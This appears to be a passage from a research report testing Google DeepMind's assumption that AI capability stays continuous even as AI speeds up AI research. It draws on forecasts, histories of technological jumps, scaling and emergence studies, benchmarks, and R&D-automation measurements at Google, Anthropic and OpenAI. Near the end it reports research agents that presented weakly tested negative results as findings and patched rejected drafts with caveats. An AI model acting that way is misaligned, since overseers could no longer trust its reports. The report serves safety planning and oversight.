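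They conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger. The average could hide a recent change. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the recent rate would already be at the threshold.

The result also depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues get it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. When Erdil and colleagues tried that shortcut on Stockfish, it gave 2.4, almost three times their more careful estimate. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely too. The table keeps the rest of the calibration and changes only this number:

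| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold recently, as companies devoted more computation to AI coding, and that would lower r and raise the threshold again. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

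An acceleration could also be short. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that stage's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, than in AI's abilities overall.

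Forecasts from more detailed models have already erred in the other direction, by underestimating the speed-up. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's estimates that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this by then at less than 4%. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The 1.7 figure relies partly on METR's guess about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because progress could settle at the new pace.

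### What economists expect

The economists Shah and colleagues cite disagree widely. William Nordhaus argued in 2021 that explosive growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs to production. He concluded from the economic data that growth of 20% a year was a century or more away. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add no more than 0.9% to US output over ten years. In a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues, the median forecast among expert economists was world growth of 2% a year for the rest of the century.

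Others take explosive growth seriously. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed 12 arguments for and against it in 2023 and gave even odds that AI would speed up growth about tenfold by 2100. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed economic models and found that AI could greatly increase growth in many of them. Tom Davidson modelled the transition from 20% automation to nearly full automation, and his median estimate was that it would take three years.

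Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. If machines can replace workers in every task, output can grow as fast as people can build machines, but if some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit growth.

Economic forecasts are also indirect evidence about the loop inside an AI company. Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on the whole US economy over a decade. AI research could accelerate long before its results spread that far, so his forecast and Google DeepMind's acceleration assumption could both be right.

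Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, most groups expected economic growth of no more than 4% a year even if AI advanced rapidly. AI industry specialists expected more, which may reflect either better knowledge of the technology or an interest in promoting it.

### What AI researchers expect

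Shah and colleagues also cite surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. The surveys asked how likely technological progress was to become more than ten times faster within five years of high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In each survey, most respondents chose "quite likely", "likely" or "about even chance" over the two less likely options. That majority includes people who chose "about even chance", so it is weaker support for acceleration than it sounds.

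The 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, had 2,778 respondents. Their median probability of explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 20%, according to Shah and colleagues.

Researchers answered the next edition of the survey in December 2024, and it came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, counts 1,580 analysed responses. The date by which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042. This change is evidence about when the loop might start, but not about whether it would accelerate.

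The wording of the questions made a large difference. When the survey asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date was 2098, and the survey report could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Only about 10% of the people invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey sampled from.

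Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier laboratories. A survey with few laboratory staff may therefore understate how seriously the people closest to the work take the possibility of explosive growth, though those people may also overestimate the importance of what they are building.

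Cybernews polled a smaller group of 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought recursive self-improvement already existed. Cybernews described it as AI that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. AI could fit this description even if progress were slowing down because each improvement was harder to find than the last.

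In a pilot study by METR in August 2025, participants estimated the chance that effective computation (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate forecasts.

Those forecasts, like the estimates of r, support Shah and colleagues' claim that acceleration is plausible enough to plan for. They don't show that it is likely, but even an 8% chance is too high to ignore when acceleration could leave people with too little time to prevent severe harm.

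## Historical and scaling studies on sudden jumps

Google DeepMind's plan depends on capability increasing smoothly relative to the inputs, even if AI research accelerates. Shah and colleagues expect this because large jumps are rare in technology and broad measures of AI capability have risen steadily so far. They call this evidence "relatively robust" and find the arguments for a future jump weak.

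### Jumps in the history of technology

Their historical evidence comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until 2021) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. Katja Grace, who also led the surveys of AI researchers, and three colleagues looked for inventions that had put some measure of technology far ahead of schedule.

They started with likely candidates for sudden jumps, such as the cotton gin, chose something measurable about each, and worked out how fast it had been improving. The size of a jump is the number of years by which it was ahead of the old trend. Suppose a record stood at 50, had been rising by 1 a year, and reached 210 ten years later. That would be 160 years of progress in ten years, or a jump of 150 years.

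The group counted jumps equivalent to more than ten years of progress and called them large if they reached a hundred years. It called a jump robust if, in its judgement, the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Of the 38 trends it studied, 12 had at least one jump that was both large and robust, and ten events accounted for all of those jumps.

The atomic bomb was a sudden jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT, which put them roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend. Another jump came in 1919, when the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic put the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend.

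The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, is a less certain case. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the size of British naval ships had been growing hyperbolically, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend. A feedback loop could also make AI progress hyperbolic, so a leap that looked enormous against an exponential trend might fit a hyperbolic one.

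AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* infers that the base rate for a large jump in any given technology is extremely low. It finds the arguments that AGI will be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

It is hard to turn this history into a probability for AI because the estimate depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per new record. On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which suggests a 0.5% chance over five years. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. If AI developers set a new record every two months, there would be 30 records in five years, and the chance of at least one large jump would be about 34%. Both figures are probably too high because AI Impacts picked trends that it suspected of jumping.

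Measuring jumps in years of progress can also make large ones look small in a field that moves as fast as AI. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 150 points. Progress from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the leading model of September 2026 totals about 41 points. If a company made that gain in one step, its safety plans would very likely be useless, but the jump would equal less than three years of progress and be too small for the group's list.

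This makes the AI trends in the investigation less reassuring. The group found no jump of more than ten years in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, but its page on AGI shows a jump of a little over five years in 2007. The group also found no ten-year jump from AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012. Grace (2020) describes AlexNet as only a few years ahead of the trend, though there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

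The investigation also measures progress against time, while Google DeepMind's assumption is about inputs. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which Grace presumes was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. Part of the 1945 jump therefore came from a surge in research effort, and Google DeepMind would count that part as staying on trend. The surge probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because fission was new physics and no amount of spending on chemical explosives would have produced a 4,500-fold improvement. Nobody has redone the other cases by measuring progress against research effort, so the base rate for jumps relative to inputs could be lower or higher than the published one.

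### Why many streams of research might average out

Shah and colleagues also explain why jumps should be rare in a field that attracts billions of dollars and thousands of researchers. That much effort gets divided among many smaller problems. Some complement each other, so solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Others are alternative routes to the same improvement, and their contributions add up, so a lucky month in one area tends to coincide with ordinary months elsewhere. Researchers also try the most promising ideas first, which makes it harder to find a single insight that causes a jump.

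If overall progress is the average of 100 equally important and independent streams, its month-to-month variation is a tenth of the variation in any one stream. This smoothing is much weaker if the streams are even modestly correlated. With a correlation of 0.25 between each pair, overall variation is about half that of a single stream, and adding thousands more streams would hardly reduce it.

Shah and colleagues claim only that the streams are "at least partially decorrelated", and a new architecture or training method can still improve coding, mathematics and translation together. They acknowledge that a radically different method within the current paradigm could follow its own scaling law and start well above the old one, as transformers did relative to earlier networks. They think this is unlikely to produce a large jump but do not rule it out.

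They then consider Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument from 2008, which names five sources of sudden progress:

- Cascades, in which one advance opens the way to the next.
- Cycles, in which the results of a process feed back into it.
- Insight, in which a single idea makes many problems easier.
- Recursion, in which a system improves the very thing that does the improving.
- Unknown unknowns.

Shah and colleagues accept that all five will matter and that cycles and recursion could drastically speed up progress in calendar time. But they deny that any of the five will cause jumps relative to inputs, for the reasons they gave earlier about many streams and easy ideas.

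This answer works best for cycles and recursion, because automated research counts as an input. It works less well for insight, because even if the history of a field shows that big insights are rare, a big insight would still raise capability without a matching rise in computation, data or effort. No argument about known research streams can do much to rule out unknown unknowns.

### Predicting large models from small ones

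The more direct evidence comes from studies that use small language models to predict the performance of larger ones. Owen (2024) found that scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad collections of tasks, were predictable across a tenfold increase in computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points.

At its worst, the prediction error was larger than the difference between two generations of leading models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shah and colleagues cite estimates that training computation rose about tenfold between the two.

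Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, did much better. They trained 104 models and linked computation to performance in two steps. The first predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next word. The second turns loss into an error rate on test questions:

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss, and the values of ε, k and γ come from the smaller models. Gadre and colleagues predicted the target model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using 20 times less computation than the target model.

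Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a collection of 46, keeping those on which a model with 154 million parameters already beat chance by at least ten points, to avoid measuring noise. This was sensible for their purposes, but it excludes tasks that small models cannot do at all, which is where a sudden ability would appear. They report that adding tasks near chance, such as MMLU, does not invalidate their results. But their largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, and they left to future work harder tests on which models do clearly better than chance.

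Predictions for single tasks were far less accurate. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the predicted error rate was off by about 80% for two of the three training datasets. The accuracy of predictions for the average also depended on one relatively large model. When Gadre and colleagues left it out, the relative error of their best prediction rose from 0.05% to more than 10%.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. The other 28 include tasks on which models got worse with scale or whose results were noisy or showed no trend, so they can't all be counted as sudden gains. But they do show that the smooth average hides large differences between tasks.

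In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a general factor in the scores of 77 existing models from 21 families. A single component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three components explained about 97%. Within a family of models trained in similar ways, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of computation. Shah and colleagues note that this pattern covers five orders of magnitude, and take it to suggest that something like general competence scales smoothly.

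The line differs for each family, however, because some developers get more capability out of the same computation. Ruan and colleagues found that computation alone was a poor predictor across families. Their results therefore support continuity when a company scales up a method it already uses, but provide less evidence about what happens when it switches to a better one.

Their strongest result is that curves fitted to weaker models predicted how stronger ones would perform on four tasks that other researchers had considered unpredictable. They published the formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. In a separate test, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the scores of weaker models.

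### Emergent abilities

Those four tasks came from the literature on emergence. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Three-digit addition is a well-known example. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite results showing that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

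Shah and colleagues searched this literature for jumps from chance to above 90%, the kind that would worry them most. On most tasks with reported emergence, performance rose by no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few near-complete jumps and describe two. GPT-3 made one on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, after a more than tenfold increase in computation. GPT-4 made the other on a task called Hindsight Neglect.

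In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20 loses $88 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the gambler wins. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model first sees examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose. It must then judge a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. The examples are correct but misleading, since they make it easy to judge by the outcome.

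Researchers had chosen the task because larger models did worse on it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecast based on the earlier models would have got even the direction of change wrong. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict, although it had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation. It included only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts. The method can therefore predict how an ability will grow once smaller models show some of it, but not when a model will first solve a problem that no smaller model has solved.

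Shah and colleagues defend continuity by pointing out that both near-complete jumps came with roughly ten times more computation. Few new models are such a large step up from existing ones, and a company that trained models in between might have seen the ability arrive gradually. Ruan and colleagues make a similar point about the original studies of emergence. With only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep curve looks like a sudden jump.

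Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the cliffs come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model has to produce a five-digit number and that its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. Two ways of scoring then give very different pictures:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average share of digits right | Whole number right |
|---|---|---|
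| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

A score that gives credit for each correct digit rises steadily, while one that requires the whole number stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench were scored on exact answers or multiple choice, and that the trends became smoother under measures that gave partial credit.

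Berti and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, a measure that counts wrong digits records only one error, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also cite Du and colleagues, who found that sharp improvements on two large tests persisted under smoother measures. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

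Shah and colleagues concede that, for general capabilities, people often care about the abrupt measure. For example, a program that is 90% correct may not run. They also suspect that researchers tend to find the smooth measure only after noticing the jump. A smooth measure would help a safety team only if the team had chosen it beforehand and knew how to convert it into practical ability.

A newer explanation, from Zhao and colleagues in 2026, partly supports both sides. They trained between 200 and 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the size at which an ability appears, the models split into two distinct groups, one that learned it and one that didn't. The share that learned it rose smoothly with size. The split was still visible when they scored the models with a smooth measure.

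If this also holds for frontier models, it's a problem for Google DeepMind's approach. A company can't train its flagship model 200 times to see how the results vary. It trains the model once and gets one of the possible outcomes by chance, so it could see an ability appear suddenly even though the underlying probabilities had changed gradually. But the finding may not hold for frontier models, because Zhao and colleagues worked with toy problems and with partly retrained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

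In 2025, Sun and Wang studied thousands of openly available models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This supports continuity for models in general, but combining the results of so many models would smooth out the kind of split that Zhao and colleagues found.

### Elicitation and thresholds

Most of these studies vary only the size of a model. Developers also improve elicitation, the methods that draw out what a model can do, such as further training, better prompts, and scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and keep notes). These improvements can be cheap compared with training a new model. Shah and colleagues accept that including them might make the jumps look larger.

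They are most concerned about methods that someone outside the company discovers. A company can't control when that happens, as it can with the release of a new model. If such a method worked on models already in use, many people could suddenly gain access to capabilities that no safety team had tested.

Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most compelling argument for future jumps. The argument is that a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They compare this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The technique helps only models above a certain size. But performance with it improves smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is the point where it starts to outperform the older way of prompting. They conclude that crossing a threshold is unlikely to matter much, since technology is full of thresholds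 and jumps are still rare.

The history of flight suggests a less reassuring conclusion. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. By then they were far faster than ships, and Grace points out that years of gradual gains in speed showed up in the record all at once. An AI system might similarly improve for years at writing code and finding errors, yet be unable to complete a research project until it could work unsupervised for long enough.

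The first intercontinental missile crossed a threshold too, and put the speed of military delivery about 500 years ahead of trend. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to beat aircraft by a wide margin. Grace thinks that people watching rocket speeds could have predicted this, although the record for crossing the Atlantic did not show it coming.

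AI Impacts makes an economic argument against thresholds in the things people value. If guns became a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would spend far more to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would not jump even though bullet speed did. The group presents this as theory and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also offers little reassurance about safety, because a dangerous capability is still dangerous when it is expensive.

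### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Newer results broadly fit the picture of smooth general progress with abrupt gains on particular tests. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 167 for that model in September 2026, an average gain of about 14 points a year since o1. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index began rising almost twice as fast after April 2024, but the pace since then has been fairly steady.

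AI performance in mathematics rose much more abruptly. When Epoch released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected the benchmark and cut this tier from 50 problems to 43. But corrections cannot account for most of a rise that large.

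The third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles is interactive. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September using the foundation's standard software for like-for-like comparisons, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

This apparent jump may fit the S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues would expect, on which the ratio of points gained to points missed grows at a steady rate. That ratio was about 1 to 199 in March, 3 to 7 in July and 5 to 3 in September, roughly tripling each month in both periods. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and a score near zero is hard to measure precisely, but the results are at least compatible with a very steep, smooth curve. Scores on the standard test also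 did not go from near zero to above 90% in a single step, though a company that tested its models only every six months would have missed everything in between.

Benchmarks like these also exaggerate how sudden progress is. Their designers choose problems that current models cannot solve, so scores start near zero. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can no longer show whether the next one is slightly or vastly better.

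The ARC-AGI-3 results also show that elicitation can greatly change a model's score. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The 37-point gain came from the software around the model, so a safety team that had tested Astra only in the standard setup would have badly underestimated its ability on these puzzles.

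### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was above trend on cybersecurity tasks. The model's score on a general index of capability, however, was reportedly near trend.

On Google DeepMind's definition, this counts in favour of continuity, because a sudden gain in one field is tolerable as long as weaknesses in other skills hold the model back. That argument is weaker for cybersecurity, because attacking a computer system requires planning, programming and recovering from mistakes. A model that can do this by itself already has many of the skills that are supposed to be missing. Shah and colleagues also include cyberattacks among the harms they want to prevent, and a model could cause serious damage with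 them without being ahead of trend in biology or law.

METR also estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That model was released in February 2026, a month before METR evaluated Mythos Preview. METR had found in January that the time horizon was doubling every 89 days, and at that rate it takes 37 days to go from 12 hours to 16.

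The lower bound therefore fits the trend but doesn't rule out a jump, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result would have looked much the same whether Mythos Preview's horizon was 17 hours or 60.

### The missing inputs

All these recent series plot capability against calendar time, so they cannot show whether capability grows continuously relative to inputs. Most of those inputs are also secret. OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's size, hardware, training computation or dataset, citing competition and safety. Shah and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of how much the computation had grown even for Hindsight Neglect, one of their two main examples.

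Cunningham and colleagues put the gain from tripling algorithmic efficiency at about seven index points. If extra training computation is worth the same, a rise of 15 points a year takes about a tenfold increase in the two combined. A new model five points above trend could then be a real jump, or the company could have used 2.2 times as much computation as outsiders assumed.

The scaling studies plot performance against some inputs but not all. Owen, Gadre and Ruan all relate performance to computation, and Gadre also varies the amount of data. None of them measures research effort, so the best evidence for continuity comes from experiments that leave out the input that would drive the acceleration.

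## Measurements of AI speeding up AI development

When Shah and colleagues called the feedback loop plausible in April 2025, few public figures existed on how much AI research was done by AI. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some, and METR has examined Anthropic's internal data. Their figures cover three different quantities:

- The share of tasks automated is how much of the work AI does, such as the percentage of a company's code that it writes.
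- Research output is how much work gets done in total, such as the number of experiments a team runs in a month.
- The rate of capability gain is how fast the resulting models improve.

Only a rise in the rate of capability gain would show that AI progress is accelerating. The share of tasks automated and the amount of research output provide data on research effort, which the scaling studies left out. A developer would need both measures to judge whether a sudden capability gain was in line with the research effort that produced it.

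A large change in the share of work that AI automates can have a small effect on progress. Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code and that AI does 80% of the coding instantly. A job of 100 hours now takes 60, so the researchers' output rises by 67%. If research effort depends equally on people's work and on computation for experiments, and the company has no extra computation, research effort rises by only 29%.

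In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd thinks the clearest signal of an acceleration is an upward curve in benchmark results. Writing when Claude Mythos Preview was new, he thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

### Google's figures

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. As Google Cloud describes it, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which versions to build on. The method therefore works only on problems whose answers a computer can score.

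AlphaEvolve discovered a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, according to Google DeepMind (2025). VentureBeat explains that the gain comes from machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, but still have another to spare. Google had been using this method for over a year by the time of the announcement, so AI was already adding slightly to the company's computing supply before the safety paper came out.

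AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the small programs used to train Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and the chip designers checked the change before adopting it.

These gains are measured but small, and the training result is a case of AI making its own development more efficient. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a 1% saving in training time equals about three days of ordinary progress. The program that AlphaEvolve sped up can have taken at most about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved at most about 5%. To accelerate progress, AI would have to find many such savings at an increasing rate.

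Google has also said that AI wrote 25% of its new code in October 2024 and 75% in April 2026. These figures cover the whole company, including products that have little to do with AI research. They also don't show whether Google was producing more code. The same increase would occur if people wrote as much code as before and the total tripled, or if the total stayed the same and people wrote a third as much.

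### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure automation

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers only AI research and development. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude takes charge of a piece of work while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work on Anthropic's graph but completed none of it autonomously. The rise from 1% to 26% is still large for six months, but such a share can grow without AI replacing anyone. If Claude makes small experiments easier to run, researchers may run many more of them.

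Anthropic has also reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that contributors merged eight times as much code per day that spring as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, and a commenter on his post discussed how the eightfold rise relates to research output. If every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work originally took half the time, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise would mean either that coding used to take far more than half the time or that researchers now write much more code per project. In the second case, each line probably contributes less.

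Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

OpenAI announced in September 2026, based on its own measurements, that it had built an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for a lot of help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

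OpenAI also published figures on how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June they had worked fewer total hours than the staff. However, these figures count time an agent spends on a dead end the same as time it spends solving a problem.

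The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company acknowledges that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may not account for all of the increase. High-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest because the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks.

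### What agents can do without help

Naam thinks OpenAI's data is a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is near. OpenAI's models succeeded without intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they were 80% reliable on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July than on average over the first seven months of the year. Based on a general index of capability, he would have expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to be that reliable on tasks 16 times as long, or about four hours.

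OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. That is compatible with Naam's reading if most of the improvement came on tasks where people helped. Researchers also gave agents more complex work over the year, which could hide progress if the later tasks were harder in ways that their estimated length didn't capture. The data stop in July, before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The data are therefore decent evidence that agents were far from working alone that summer, but weaker evidence that agents had stopped improving.

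Agents can also save people a lot of time without being reliable enough to work alone. An agent that succeeds at 86% of short tasks would complete 20 in a row without help only about one time in 20, if its failures were independent. But a researcher who stepped in after each failure would do so only about three times. Naam's figures are therefore much stronger evidence against fully autonomous research than against a speed-up of human research.

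In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems where no automatic score shows whether they are making progress. The problems were the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble what it was built for.

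An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for AI use and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They gave the agent's two papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem they met. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents also began with ideas much like those of the original researchers.

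But the agents gave up on those ideas too quickly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected promising hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. When their own automated reviews rejected the drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

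Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw similar failures. But the experiments covered only two research questions. The reviewers may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The reviews were so negative, though, that bias probably doesn't explain them.

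A bigger uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most development consists of improving well-defined scores, agents with poor research judgement could still speed it up a great deal. Agents have improved quickly on such tasks. Anthropic reports that their success on a benchmark of reproducing published papers' results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

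### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best evidence about the rate of capability gain comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. It looked at how Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, scored on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

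The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess, taking other evidence into account, was that progress had become about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The speedup applies to well-specified tasks, so it does not contradict the failures Kirgis and colleagues saw in open-ended research.

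METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but could not explain why it had lasted. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

AI may account for only part of this doubling. If it accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, which is also what Lifland and colleagues inferred. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1 at the ends of METR's range.

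The difference matters because Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

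In September, Anthropic again reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. However, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

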